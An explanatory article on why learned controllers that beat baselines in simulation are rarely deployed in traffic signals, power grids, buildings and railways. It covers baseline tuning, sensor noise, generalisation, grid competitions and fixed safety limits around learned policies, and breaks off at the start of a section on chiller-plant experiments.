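# Why Learned Controllers That Win in Simulation Stay Out of Public Infrastructure

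## How traffic, power, building and rail systems are controlled today

A controller is a device or program that takes measurements from equipment and sends back commands to keep it working as intended. Traffic signals, power grids, the heating and cooling of large buildings, and railways all depend on controllers, and engineers wrote the rules for nearly all of them. Researchers have also built learned controllers, which get their rules for choosing actions from training on data or in a simulator. In simulation, learned controllers often beat the baseline, which is the existing or conventional controller they are compared with. Few of them run real streets, substations, buildings or railway lines.

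Traffic, power, building and rail systems each have one part that optimises, for example by choosing signal timings, temperature schedules or the order of trains, and another that protects people and equipment. A learned controller would usually replace only the optimising part, and engineers normally keep the protective part whichever optimiser they use.

### The control loop at one junction

The control system at a crossroads with signals repeatedly measures traffic, decides what the signals should do and acts on that decision. Wire loops in the road surface, cameras or radar detect vehicles. A computer in a roadside cabinet then decides which phase comes next or how long the current one lasts. A phase is a group of compatible movements that get a green light together. The computer sends its decision to load switches, which power the lamps. As drivers move off, the queues and detector readings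 change, and the computer uses the new readings for its next decision.

Conventional signals differ mainly in how they decide:

- Fixed-time signals ignore the traffic of the moment. An engineer works out a few timing plans from past counts, and a clock selects among them.
- Vehicle-actuated signals hold a green while vehicles keep crossing a detector, and end it when a gap appears or the green reaches its maximum.
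- Adaptive signals go further and change the timings themselves as measured traffic changes.

The best-known adaptive systems are SCOOT, from Britain, and SCATS, from Australia. According to a 2010 synthesis from the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, engineers developed both because frequent switching between stored plans could leave signals in transition most of the time, which disrupts traffic. SCOOT takes readings from detectors well upstream, estimates the queues with a traffic model, and makes small changes to the timings. SCATS applies rules to what its detectors measured in the previous interval, without a traffic model. MOVA, also British, is used mostly at isolated junctions and calculates whether a longer green would prevent more delay than it causes. City, county and state traffic departments were three quarters of the agencies that answered the National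 Academies' survey of adaptive systems, so the operator of a signal is typically a local public body.

In an American signal cabinet, a separate protective device called a conflict monitor checks the voltages on the lamp circuits. *Traffic Signal Program Handbook* (Balke, Sunkari and colleagues, 2023) lists the faults it detects: power on the lamps of two conflicting movements, missing voltage on a lamp channel, and unsatisfactory operating voltage inside the controller. Any of these faults causes the monitor to force the junction into a fail-safe state, usually flashing red in every direction. The Texas transportation department's (TxDOT) guidance page *Flashing Operation* allows only all-red flash after a malfunction. Washington State's transportation department (WSDOT) has a test procedure just for the monitor that comes with each cabinet.

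The conflict monitor is an example of a fixed safety layer, meaning conventional hardware or software that blocks or overrides unsafe commands from the controller above it. It works the same way whether the command came from a clock, SCOOT or a neural network. However, it detects only a narrow set of faults, and would not stop a controller from keeping a side street on red for ten minutes.

### Policies, rewards and training in a simulator

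The policy is the rule that the "decide" step uses to turn measurements into an action. An engineer can write one by hand ("if the side road has waited 60 seconds, switch the signal"). In reinforcement learning, a program develops one by trial and error. It tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and adjusts its choices to increase the total reward.

Chen, Fang and Sadeh (2022), in *The Real Deal*, a review of learned signal control, set out the usual mathematical form, a Markov decision process. For one junction it has these ingredients:

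- a state *s*, a numerical description of the junction, most often the number of vehicles queuing in each lane;
- an action *a*, which in 62% of the published work is the next phase and its duration;
- a transition probability Pr(*s′* | *s*, *a*), the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*;
- a reward *r*, commonly based on queue lengths or delays;
- a discount factor *γ* between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

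The value of taking action *a* in state *s*, provided that every later choice is the best one, is then

Q(*s*, *a*) = Σ over *s′* of Pr(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × [ *r*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + *γ* × max over *a′* of Q(*s′*, *a′*) ]

and the best policy picks the action with the highest Q in every state.

The second term inside the brackets matters most because it includes later rewards. Suppose the reward is minus the number of queuing cars, and the main road has green. Switching to the side road takes perhaps five seconds of yellow and all-red, during which the queues only grow. A program that counted only the rewards in the next few seconds would therefore tend to put off the switch, and could do so indefinitely. The discounted term adds the benefit of clearing the side-road queue afterwards. With *γ* at 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead still counts for about a third of its full value.

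A real junction has too many states for anyone to write down its transition probabilities, so engineers train the policy in a simulator. The most detailed simulators move each vehicle separately, with its acceleration depending on its own speed and the speeds of the vehicles around it. Over many simulated hours, the program tries different choices, including terrible ones that no city would permit on a street, and uses the resulting rewards to improve the policy. Engineers can then freeze the policy, which means it still responds to traffic but stops learning.

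*Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) reports an average delay of 27 seconds per vehicle for a learned controller in medium simulated traffic, compared with 42 for a vehicle-actuated controller and 51 for fixed timing, averaged over five runs with different random seeds. The experiment did not include SCOOT or SCATS, so the learned controller's advantage over a good adaptive system could be much smaller.

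### Power grids

Transmission companies such as TenneT in the Netherlands and RTE in France run the high-voltage grid, and distribution companies run the local lines. Most of the second-by-second control is automatic. Governors at power stations raise or lower output when the grid's frequency drifts, and a central regulator adjusts selected plants to return the frequency to 50 or 60 hertz. Other regulators keep the voltage steady.

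Protection relays are the grid's counterpart to the conflict monitor. A relay measures the current and voltage at a line or transformer. When it detects a fault, it opens a circuit breaker within a fraction of a second, without a command from the control room.

On the power grid, human dispatchers do much of the optimising, with help from software. *Potential and challenges of AI-powered decision support for short-term system operations* (Viebahn, Naglic and colleagues, 2022), a paper from TenneT, RTE and Delft University of Technology, describes their work. They switch lines, reconfigure substations, and adjust voltage setpoints and generator output, often under hard time limits and with uncertain information. An action taken now changes which actions are available later, as it does at a traffic junction, but dispatchers have far more actions to choose from.

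Checking combinations of grid changes takes much longer than checking single changes. The paper's example is a part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid where solar parks are likely to overload the lines. It has just seven controllable substations, but one of them can be reconfigured in about 200 ways, two in about 15,000 and three in about 600,000. If calculating the power flow takes a second for each option, checking all the three-substation options takes about a week. On a simulated day in the near future, a program that chose the best single change at each moment reduced the overloads but did not remove them. A simple reinforcement-learning agent removed them completely by reconfiguring two or three substations over the day.

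That is only one scenario on a small piece of grid. RTE has also run open competitions in which programs must keep a simulated network supplied, and as of 2022 even the best entries failed more than 30% of the test scenarios. Viebahn and colleagues write that reinforcement learning for grid operation had until then remained a research niche without substantial deployment.

### Buildings

The owner of a large building, or a contractor, runs its heating, ventilation and air conditioning, usually through a building management system that connects the equipment to the sensors. At the lowest level, thermostatic loops open a valve when, for example, a room is at 19 °C and the setpoint is 21 °C. A schedule above the loops determines the setpoints, and in many buildings it amounts to one temperature for working hours and another for the night.

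The controls in an ordinary building do little optimising, and only through the schedule. A learned controller would typically take over the setpoints and leave the thermostatic loops alone. Protection comes from simple local devices such as the high-temperature cut-out on a boiler, the frost thermostat on an air handler and the pressure relief valve. Mistakes also do less harm here than on a grid, since a poor choice of setpoint mostly leaves people uncomfortable or wastes energy. That may help explain why cooling was an early success. Viebahn and colleagues list data-centre cooling among the places where reinforcement learning had already worked well outside the power sector.

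### Railways

On many railways, a company or public body called the infrastructure manager runs the track and signalling. Its dispatchers decide which train goes first when the timetable breaks down. Traffic management software helps them optimise these decisions by predicting where late trains will get in each other's way.

Once a dispatcher has settled the order, a signaller or a route-setting program requests a route for each train from the interlocking, the safety system that prevents signals and points from being set for conflicting movements. The interlocking checks that the points are in the correct position and that no conflicting route is in force, and normally that the track ahead is clear. It allows the signal to clear only after these checks pass. A poor decision about the order of trains can therefore delay them by minutes, but the interlocking blocks route requests that could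 cause a fatal accident.

The European standard for this equipment makes much the same division. *EN 50129* (2026), from CENELEC, the European committee for electrical standards, covers safety-related electronic systems for signalling, including interlockings, and sets no requirements for systems unrelated to safety. It grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), a scale from 1 to 4 for how reliably a function must work, with 4 the strictest. A learned program that only proposes an order of trains to a dispatcher is therefore much easier to get approved than one that would perform any of the interlocking's functions.

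### Adaptive, predictive and learned control

The label "AI" on a product settles very little, because vendors and public agencies apply it to several kinds of controller.

An adaptive signal controller adjusts its timings to follow the traffic. A learned controller uses a rule produced by training, and is normally adaptive too. SCOOT and SCATS are adaptive but not learned. The National Academies sort such systems by how they adjust the timings. SCATS applies rules, SCOOT searches for better timings within a deliberately small range so that they don't fluctuate widely, and others search more widely until time runs out. Engineers designed these rules and searches rather than producing them through training.

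Model predictive control repeatedly optimises a plan over a forecast period, carries out only the first step, and then starts over with fresh measurements. *Deploying a Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control Algorithm* (Wang, Severino and colleagues, 2022) describes a version that ran at four junctions in Chattanooga, Tennessee, around midday on four days in June 2021. The program averaged five minutes of data from overhead cameras and from vehicles that report their speed. From this it estimated how many vehicles were on each stretch of road. It used a traffic model to work out the best division of green time, sent the new timings to the signals, waited four minutes and began again.

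Model predictive control optimises while the system is running, using a model and an objective that an engineer can read. A learned policy is optimised during training, and in service it only computes an output from an input. This makes it fast, but it also leaves no plan or forecast to inspect.

Calling a traffic controller "AI" can mislead, as a junction in San Anselmo, California, shows. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026) describes an "AI-based controller" that tracks cars, buses, bicycles and pedestrians, runs traffic simulations up to ten times a second, and selects the most effective timing from a set of allowable plans. Choosing by simulating ahead is model predictive control, or very close to it. If any part of the system is learned, it is most likely the software that recognises road users.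 The department says the system cut time spent at the junction by about 30%, which may well be a good result but is weak evidence about learned controllers. A buyer can ask whether the rule that picks the action was trained, or only the software that detects vehicles or forecasts demand.

### Shadow running, advisory mode and closed-loop operation

A new controller of any of these types can be connected to a live system in more than one way.

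In shadow running, the new controller receives live data and a computer records its choices without carrying them out. This is cheap and safe, and it reveals crude failures, such as nonsense output when a detector breaks. It is much less useful for measuring benefit, because the queues in the data result from the old controller's decisions and don't show how traffic would have responded to the new one's.

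In advisory mode, the controller proposes actions and a person decides whether to use them. Viebahn and colleagues envisage this for the grid, where the operator would choose which of the proposed actions are acceptable. Systems that don't use learning can work this way too. The National Academies describe a New York City system that tested control strategies in a traffic simulation within a 15-minute window, after which someone had to confirm the strategy by hand. Advisory mode works best when decisions are minutes apart, so a person can approve a junction's timing plan but not every change of lights.

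In closed-loop operation, the controller's choices take effect without anyone approving each one, though people can still restrict and supervise it. The Chattanooga experiment was closed-loop, but the controller ran for only two hours a day and could change only how green time was divided. Software checked that every new timing was valid before sending it, and researchers and city engineers watched through cameras. The old timings were restored afterwards.

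### How far learned control has got

Traffic Technology Today reported in 2020 that a traffic signal controller from the British firm Vivacity Labs had gone live in Greater Manchester early that year and was running three neighbouring junctions by September. The firm says in *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals*, published by Highways News, that the controller uses reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues therefore seem to have been out of date when they wrote in 2022 that, to their knowledge, nobody had ever deployed reinforcement learning for traffic signals.

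*Traffic-R1* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a small language model trained with reinforcement learning to control traffic signals. It controls ten junctions in an unnamed Chinese city, on roads that carry more than 55,000 drivers a day. In a six-week test, the average queue was 31.3, against 34.5 under manual control, which is easier to beat than a well-tuned adaptive system. In Tennessee, a learned controller has set variable speed limits on a stretch of Interstate 24.

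Learned controllers are few next to conventional systems. CiTTi Magazine's *Green means go*, an interview with David Watts of Transport for Greater Manchester, reports that the authority has over 750 junctions on SCOOT and over 250 on MOVA, with logic that has largely stayed the same for three or four decades. Saying that learned controllers stay out of public infrastructure therefore means that they are rare and work within tight bounds, not that they are absent.

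| System | How far learned control has got |
|---|---|
| Traffic | Live at a few small groups of junctions and for speed limits on one stretch of motorway |
| Power grid | Mostly simulations and early advisory tools, with dispatchers keeping the decision |
| Buildings | In use for cooling some data centres, while most ordinary buildings keep their schedules |
| Railways | Mostly research and advice on the order of trains, above a conventional interlocking |

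## Checking whether the win in simulation is real

A city or grid company usually first hears of a learned controller as a percentage, such as 30% less delay than the baseline. How much of that would be left on a real street depends a lot on how the researchers set up the comparison. Five questions are worth asking, and the order matters, because a bad answer to an early one can make the later ones irrelevant:

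1. Did the researchers tune the baseline well?
2. Are the signal phases and timing limits the ones that real equipment has to obey?
3. Did the controller have to cope with noisy and late sensor readings?
4. Did they test the policy on demand and faults that it never met in training?
5. Did they train it several times and report all the runs?

For a grid or a building, switching rules and equipment limits take the place of signal phases.

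### A well-tuned baseline

Here is an example with invented numbers. In the simulator, a junction's old fixed-time plan gives an average delay of 50 seconds per vehicle and a learned controller gives 35, a gain of 30%. But the junction has detectors, so it could also run vehicle-actuated control. With ten-year-old settings, actuated control gives 42 seconds, and the learned controller's gain over it is 17%. If an engineer spends a day retuning those settings, mainly so that a green ends sooner when traffic thins out, the actuated delay falls to 36.5 seconds and the gain shrinks to 4%.

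The same learned controller saves about 83 vehicle-hours a day compared with the fixed plan, but about 8 compared with the retuned signal. The city could save the other 75 by having an engineer spend a day retuning the signal, using equipment it already owns.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026) used the signal-timing program Synchro to re-optimise their actuated baseline for every demand pattern they tested. They gave the baseline and the learned controller the same minimum greens and clearance times. The learned controller still cut average delay by 11% to 32%, depending on the movement. The reduction was smallest for through traffic on the main road and about 30% for the side road. This is a fair comparison with actuated control, though it doesn't include an adaptive system such as SCOOT.

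The other study is *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, where the learned controller's 27 seconds of delay was 34% below the "vehicle-actuated" 42. That baseline isn't what a traffic engineer would normally mean by the word. It sets the length of each green by a formula:

green time = 15 + 45 × min(*Q*/50, 1) seconds

Here *Q* is the number of stationary vehicles on the approaches with the green. The author tuned the baseline by searching for the threshold that gave the lowest delay (50 vehicles), but the rule is still crude. If ten cars are waiting across the lanes of a wide main road, the formula gives 24 seconds of green, although a queue that short clears much sooner. An ordinary actuated signal could end the green at the first gap after the 15-second minimum. The 34% therefore probably overstates the gain over real actuated control, and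 the experiment doesn't show by how much.

### Realistic phases and street layouts

Many published learned controllers choose from a handful of phases in a simplified sequence. American signal controllers normally use eight phases in two parallel sequences, called rings, with one phase from each ring running at a time. Both rings must finish their main-road phases before either can start a side-road phase. Kwesiga and colleagues built a controller that follows this structure. It picks one of eight permitted pairs of phases, and the program rules out any pair that would violate a minimum green time or the rule about finishing together. The Kuwaiti controller has less freedom, because it keeps a fixed order of four phases and sets only the length of each green, between 15 and 60 seconds.

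Both studies represent signal limits reasonably well, but the street and its traffic less well. Kwesiga and colleagues simulated an invented junction with no right turns and left the simulator's driver behaviour at its default settings. The Kuwaiti study simulated a real junction, with its layout taken from map data and its traffic from hourly counts, but every vehicle is an identical passenger car whose driver never runs a red light.

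Pedestrians are missing too, as they are from nearly all of this research. Chen and colleagues cite a survey of 160 papers in which one paper accounted for pedestrians and three for anything other than private vehicles. Leaving pedestrians out affects the size of the gain, because a learned controller gets much of its advantage from flexible timing, and pedestrians reduce that flexibility. If someone needs 20 seconds to cross a wide main road, the side road has to stay green for at least that long, however few cars are on it.

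The best evidence on street layout comes from a benchmark called RESCO. *Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks for Traffic Signal Control* (Ault and Sharon, 2021) ran the same tests on several learned controllers, including MPLight and FMA2C, whose inventors had reported top results. MPLight uses one policy for all junctions. FMA2C gives each junction its own controller, and a manager for each district sets goals for the controllers there.

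They first checked that their versions of these methods worked. On a regular four-by-four grid, MPLight had 11% less delay or travel time than a simple queue-balancing rule, close to the 13% its inventors had reported. FMA2C beat a greedy rule by 20% on a similar grid, a bigger margin than in the original publication.

Ault and Sharon then moved the methods to parts of Cologne and Ingolstadt, with the real road layouts and calibrated demand. They compared them with an older and simpler approach, independent deep Q-learning, in which each junction learns for itself with no explicit coordination. These are the average delays per vehicle, in seconds, at each method's best point in training:

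| Task | Independent Q-learning | MPLight | FMA2C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cologne, one corridor | 24 | 84 | 25 |
| Cologne, a district | 22 | 60 | 33 |
| Ingolstadt, one corridor | 31 | 48 | 49 |
| Ingolstadt, a district | 60 | 78 | 90 |

The simple method won all four. Ault and Sharon suspect MPLight's shared policy is the problem, because real junctions differ from one another far more than those in a synthetic grid.

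RESCO shows that a ranking of methods on a synthetic grid can reverse on a real street plan. That is a serious problem for the literature, because 62% of papers used synthetic networks and traffic, according to a count that Chen and colleagues cite. Reading RESCO as evidence against learned control in general, as some do, goes too far. Its conventional baselines were fixed timing and two simple rules, with no actuated control among them.

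### Noisy and late sensors

A simulator tracks the exact position of every car, and many researchers pass those positions directly to the controller. Chen and colleagues report that 67% of the papers in one survey named no source for the measurements their controllers used. On the street, wire loops are accurate but wear out, while cameras become less accurate at night and in bad weather. Weak connections between junctions lose data or deliver it late.

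Delay alone can make a controller's decisions worse. Cars leave a queue at roughly one every two seconds per lane, so a count that arrives five seconds late can be wrong by two or three cars in each lane. That error is enough to change the decision when a policy compares a queue of six cars with a queue of eight.

None of the three traffic studies tested this properly:

- Kwesiga and colleagues gave their controller the exact number of vehicles in each lane and left sensor failures to future work.
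- Ault and Sharon assumed full information about traffic within 200 metres of each junction.
- The Kuwaiti controller received the queue and the accumulated waiting time in every lane, while the sensors at the real junction only count vehicles as they pass. Someone would have to estimate the queues from those counts, and the experiment leaves out the error this would add.

Chen and colleagues describe earlier work that ran such tests by adding random noise to queue lengths or making simulated detectors fail. They also describe how Surtrac, an adaptive system in service that doesn't use reinforcement learning, handles detector errors. Its designers corrected for queues that the detectors undercounted but tolerated overcounts, because those only leave some green time unused. A buyer could therefore ask for separate results with undercounting and overcounting detectors.

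### Demand and faults outside the training

Kwesiga and colleagues measured their 11–32% gain on demand pattern A, which the controller had trained on. They also ran a harder test, in which they trained one policy on pattern A alone and another on patterns A, B and C, then ran both on patterns that neither had seen. They measured how much two patterns differ on a scale where 0 means identical.

Pattern D was the furthest from A, at 0.60. The policy trained only on pattern A did worse than actuated control on pattern D for eastbound traffic, both going straight and turning left. The policy with varied training beat actuated control on most movements, but delays were slightly longer on two side-road left turns with 60 vehicles an hour each. The reward adds up delay over all vehicles, so a movement with few cars has little effect on it. A city might not accept longer delays on those turns in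 exchange for shorter ones elsewhere, and an average for the whole junction would not show the difference.

The varied training probably helped in part because it brought the policy closer to the test, since pattern B is only 0.35 away from D. A buyer should therefore ask how far the test demand was from the nearest training pattern, not just whether it was new.

The choice of hours also affects the percentage. Kwesiga and colleagues kept demand between 50% and 105% of the junction's capacity. They explain that minimum green times determine most of the timing when traffic is light, and that when demand is well above capacity, most phases run to their maximum length, so any controller behaves much like a fixed plan. Their percentages cover the hours when a better controller can help most, and the gain over a whole day would probably be smaller.

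The Kuwaiti study did cover whole days. Its policy was trained on weekday traffic and then run on weekend traffic, where its delay was 25% below the formula-based baseline on Friday and 34% below on Saturday. The reduction was 26% when demand was 15% lower than in training, and 37% when demand was 15% higher. These results are encouraging for ordinary variation in traffic, but the tests didn't include broken sensors, incidents, bad weather or special events.

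### Several training runs

A reinforcement learning policy starts from random numbers and tries random actions, so two training runs with identical settings can produce policies of very different quality. Researchers should therefore train with several seeds, the numbers that fix these random choices.

Ault and Sharon used five, and their results vary greatly depending on which rounds of training are reported. On the Ingolstadt district, MPLight reached its best average delay, 78 seconds, after 64 rounds, but ended above 200. When methods were judged by their best round, independent PPO had the lowest delay in four of the six tasks. But it failed to settle in two tasks and settled on a much worse policy in a third. When methods were judged by their last ten rounds, independent Q-learning had the lowest delay in five of the six tasks.

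Some studies appear to vary the seed only in testing, which is much weaker evidence than repeating the training. The Kuwaiti study reports a spread of less than 0.5% across five seeds, but lists them as evaluation seeds, which suggests that one trained policy was tested on five random streams of traffic. Kwesiga and colleagues similarly ran each test ten times, apparently with a single trained version of each policy. Repeated tests show that the result doesn't depend on a lucky hour of traffic, but they don't show whether a second training run would work as well. A city will want to know that when it changes a lane and has to retrain the controller.

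Training can also go wrong in less obvious ways. When the Kuwaiti author removed the penalties for queues and waiting from the reward, leaving only a bonus for vehicles served, average delay rose to 77 seconds, compared with 49 seconds for fixed timing under the same conditions.

### The power grid contests

Grid researchers have done much of this checking in public. RTE's Learning to Run a Power Network contests, which began in 2019, give every entrant the same simulated grid. A program can act every five minutes. If it leaves a line overloaded for too long, the line disconnects and its power shifts to other lines. The run ends if any generator or group of customers loses its connection.

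van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, describe the scoring that the organisers introduced in 2020. An immediate blackout scores −100, doing nothing scores 0 and finishing safely scores 80. A perfect program that also minimised energy losses would score 100.

Learned controllers have won most of the contests, usually with help from hand-written rules, but programs that learned nothing have often finished close behind. In one 2020 contest, second place went to an expert system that simulated 200 possible changes and chose among them. In 2022 the runner-up combined brute-force search with a conventional optimiser; its team had also tried reinforcement learning but got no better results. Third place that year went to a program that picked the best of 1,000 randomly selected actions at each step. The second-placed team in 2021,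 when the contest was about alerting human operators, also used a greedy search to run the grid.

The 2022 winner had a real advantage over a serious baseline. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues, 2023) compares it with an optimiser that could only redispatch, meaning change the output of power stations, which is expensive. The winning program could also reconfigure substations, which costs almost nothing. It had a survival rate of 82%, compared with 75% for the optimiser, and cut redispatching costs by 60%. Part of that gain surely comes from being able to reconfigure substations at all, rather than from learning how to do it well. The team expects smaller savings on a real grid, partly because operators would avoid some of the reconfigurations.

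van der Sar and colleagues also ran a cleaner comparison, on a small grid with 14 substations. Their greedy program waits until a line is close to its limit, simulates every permitted change one step ahead and takes the best. The learned controllers could make the same changes, apart from the tuned version for the grid under attack, which had a shorter list. In half of the tests, an opponent in the simulator attacked the grid by disconnecting lines.

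| Program | Runs finished, no attacks | Time survived, no attacks | Time survived, with attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0% | 21% | 1.9% |
| Greedy search | 100% | 100% | 9.0% |
| Learned, trained without attacks | 79% | 87% | 4.7% |
| Learned, trained with attacks | 35% | 58% | 5.7% |
| Learned, tuned separately for each setting | 94% | 97% | 8.6% |

No program finished a single run under attack. The attacks may have been unreasonably hard, since other researchers found that losing certain lines makes this grid almost impossible to operate. Without attacks, though, the greedy search was perfect, and the learned controller did worse even after careful tuning.

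The argument for learned controllers is mostly about speed. The greedy search took 0.37 seconds per decision to check 133 possible changes, while the learned controller took about 0.002 seconds. The 36-substation contest grid has about 65,000 possible changes. At the same speed per change, checking them all would take about three minutes of every five-minute step, and each simulation takes longer on a bigger grid. Contestants avoided this by cutting the list to a few hundred or a few thousand changes, which may discard useful ones.

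### Larger and more realistic grids

Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) worked with grid operators to build *RL2Grid*, a standard set of tests on the contest simulator. The score is the share of a month that the grid stays in operation. They combined common learning algorithms with two rules based on what human operators do. Under the first, the controller leaves the grid alone while every line is below 95% of its capacity. Under the second, it also returns substations to their normal layout once the danger has passed.

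On a grid with 14 substations, the best algorithm scored 0.74 on its own and 0.99 with the first rule. On a grid with 118 substations, planned maintenance, random line failures and batteries, the same algorithm scored 0.04 on its own and at best 0.28 with a rule, or about eight days out of a month. These were the easiest versions of the tests, with 50 actions the researchers had selected in advance. Every run on the larger grid stopped after 48 hours of computing, so longer runs might score higher than 0.28.

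The rules clearly helped, but the main results include no score for the rules without learning, so a reader can't tell how much of the 0.99 came from the learned part. This omission is important because the greedy search did so well on a grid of the same size.

The researchers trained a separate policy for each grid, so the drop from 0.99 to 0.28 doesn't measure how one policy performs when moved to a new network. Hardly anyone seems to have tested that. Van der Sar and colleagues found no work on transferring learned experience to a new grid layout, although the layout of a real grid changes with every new line and maintenance outage.

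The simulator also differs from a real control room in ways that matter. Marchesini and colleagues list several:

- Operators must keep the grid secure against the loss of any single component, while the simulator only makes some lines fail at random.
- The simulator lets a line overheat and then disconnects it, which operators try to prevent at all costs.
- In a real substation, operators can't connect every element to every busbar (the conductors that join lines together), so some of the layouts a policy learns to use don't exist.
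- The demand and generation data are synthetic, and real grids can have thousands of connection points.

Some of these differences make the simulated task harder than the real one and others make it easier, so simply lowering the scores would not correct them.

Fuxjäger and colleagues tested what happens when only the wind forecast is wrong. They had their program plan substation changes for a forecast day, then altered the wind. They raised all wind output by 10% in one case and lowered it by 10% in another. In two more cases, they raised it by 25% in one half of the grid and lowered it by 25% in the other. More than three quarters of the planned actions still reduced congestion compared with doing nothing, but a small share made the overloads much worse, which the team calls potentially disastrous. That small share matters more to a grid operator than the average, and a survival score doesn't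 show it.

### Buildings

The baseline needs especially careful checking in buildings, where it may be a day-and-night schedule that nobody has adjusted for years. A learned controller that turns the heating down before people leave will easily beat such a schedule, but so will a better schedule set by a caretaker. Before crediting a simulated saving to learning, an owner would want to know how much a retuned schedule and model predictive control save in the same simulator.

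### How far the remedies go

Researchers know about these problems and usually reply that the gap between simulation and reality is closing. Results from 2025 and 2026 support this only in part. The researchers cite better simulators, offline data (records of how the real system has behaved), and randomised training, which varies conditions such as demand, weather and sensor errors in the simulator so that the policy can't depend on one exact version of the world.

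Randomised training has the best evidence. Kwesiga and colleagues trained a policy on three demand patterns instead of one, which fixed most of the failure on pattern D and barely reduced performance on pattern A. The policy took about 1,250 simulated hours to settle instead of 500. The same idea worked poorly on the grid. The controller that van der Sar and colleagues trained under line attacks survived slightly longer when attacked, but on a calm grid it finished only 35% of its runs, compared with 79% for the one trained without attacks. Variation seems to help when a good policy can handle all of it, and to hurt when many of the training situations are impossible to handle.

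Better simulators mostly make the claimed gain more believable, but they don't necessarily improve the policy. They also require measurements that researchers often can't get. The Kuwaiti study had real traffic counts, but checking its simulated queues and delays against real ones would have required more data and the traffic authority's approval.

There is little evidence for using offline data. Like shadow running, these records show only what followed from the decisions actually made. Several grid contestants trained policies to imitate good decisions, and van der Sar and colleagues consider this approach promising. But in the 2020 entry they describe in most detail, the decisions came from a greedy search inside the simulator, so the policy inherited any errors in the simulator.

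All of these 2025 and 2026 experiments also tested their policies in the same simulator they used for training. They changed the demand or cut some lines, but the simulated drivers and physics stayed the same. A buyer could ask for an inexpensive test that is closer to real conditions, such as running the policy in a different simulator, or in the same one after adjusting it to match how quickly queues clear at the site.

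## Choosing which decisions to hand over and fixing their limits

Even a policy that passes every check in the simulator will sometimes choose badly on a real system. When Fuxjäger and colleagues added errors to the wind forecast, a few of their program's grid actions made overloads much worse. Before connecting a learned controller, its owner has to choose which decisions it may make and what will stop the bad ones.

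In one of two basic designs, the policy makes the safety decisions itself. At a junction it would switch the lamps directly, including the yellow and the all-red, and would have to learn never to give crossing streams green at the same time. In the other, a fixed safety layer enforces limits and the policy only optimises within them. It might set a green between 8 and 40 seconds, while the cabinet times the yellow and the conflict monitor checks the lamps.

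If the policy makes the safety decision, someone has to show that it decides correctly in every state it could encounter, and training doesn't prove this. Braband and Schäbe (2022) wrote in *The application of artificial intelligence in railway technology for safety-relevant applications* that nobody had yet managed a safety case (a documented argument that a system is safe enough for its use) for an AI that makes a safety-relevant decision alone. If the policy only optimises within fixed limits, engineers can concentrate their proof on those limits, using methods they already know. The learned controller on Interstate 24 in Tennessee works this way, with fixed guards between the policy and the speed signs. However, writing down the limits takes a lot of work, and the policy loses any gain that lies outside them.

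### Four ways to enforce a limit

Engineers can remove forbidden actions before the policy chooses. Kwesiga and colleagues did this by having their program rule out any pair of phases that would cut a minimum green short. The policy then can't choose a forbidden action, as long as the program has the current state right. If the program miscounts how long the side road has been green, it will remove the wrong actions.

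Clipping happens after the choice. If the policy asks for 55 seconds of green and the limit is 40, the signal gets 40. A neater version scales the output so that it can't leave the permitted range at all. Meess, Gerner and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control Optimization*, planned this for Ingolstadt, a German city with over 100 actuated junctions. The existing signal plan already gives each phase an earliest and a latest switching time, *T*min and *T*max. The policy outputs two numbers between 0 and 1, called *x* and *y* here, which set a narrower window:

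earliest switch = *T*min + *x* × (*T*max − *T*min)

latest switch = earliest switch + *y* × (*T*max − earliest switch)

Suppose the plan allows a switch between 8 and 40 seconds after the phase begins, and the policy outputs 0.25 and 0.5. The window is then 16 to 28 seconds, and the ordinary controller ends the phase within that window when it detects a gap in traffic. The switch happens at a time the city's engineers already allowed, whatever the network outputs.

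Limits on single numbers don't catch bad combinations, such as four green times that each fit their own range but together overrun the signal cycle. A separate program can check the whole proposed action against written rules and reject any action that breaks them. On a power grid, the checker could calculate the power flow after each switching action and refuse any that would overload a line. The checker guarantees only what the rules cover, and only if the measurements are right.

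When the policy's command is rejected, the equipment still needs one, and it usually comes from the old controller. Operators know how that controller behaves, but switching to it doesn't undo what the policy has already done, so it may start with a long queue or an overheated building. The fallback also works only if someone keeps the old controller installed, tuned and connected to working sensors.

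### What can still go wrong inside the limits

A policy can obey every rule and still be useless. In the Ingolstadt scheme, if both outputs are close to 0, the window shrinks to a single moment 8 seconds after the phase begins. A busy main road would then get only 8 seconds of green per cycle, and the queue would grow all morning. Meess and colleagues expect their limits to guarantee a minimum level of performance even in traffic the policy wasn't trained on. That is true only if the worst timing the limits allow is tolerable, and limits that narrow also leave less room for improvement.

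Fallback can cause constant switching. Suppose a junction switches to the old controller whenever more than 30 cars are queuing, and back to the policy as soon as there are fewer. The two controllers could then swap every minute or so, each disrupting the other's timings. Engineers can prevent this by setting a lower threshold for the return to the policy (15 cars, say), by imposing a minimum time between swaps, or by requiring a person to switch the policy back on.

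Permitted actions can also do harm in combination. A long green may release more cars than the next street can hold, so that they block the junction beyond it, even though both signals stay within their limits. Engineers could limit the outcome, such as the number of cars in that street, but they can guarantee only limits on commands. To enforce a limit on outcomes, they have to forecast what each command will lead to, and forecasts are sometimes wrong.

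### The DeepMind and Trane chiller experiments

All of this came up in two live experiments on cooling large buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind and Google worked with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems. One site was a chiller plant serving several buildings on a university campus. The other was a commercial complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

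A chiller plant makes the cold water that cools a building's air. It has several chillers, pumps and cooling towers, and hand-written rules normally determine which of them run and at what temperatures. The learned controller, BCOOLER, took control of 12 of these settings. Its reward was the negative of the plant's energy use.

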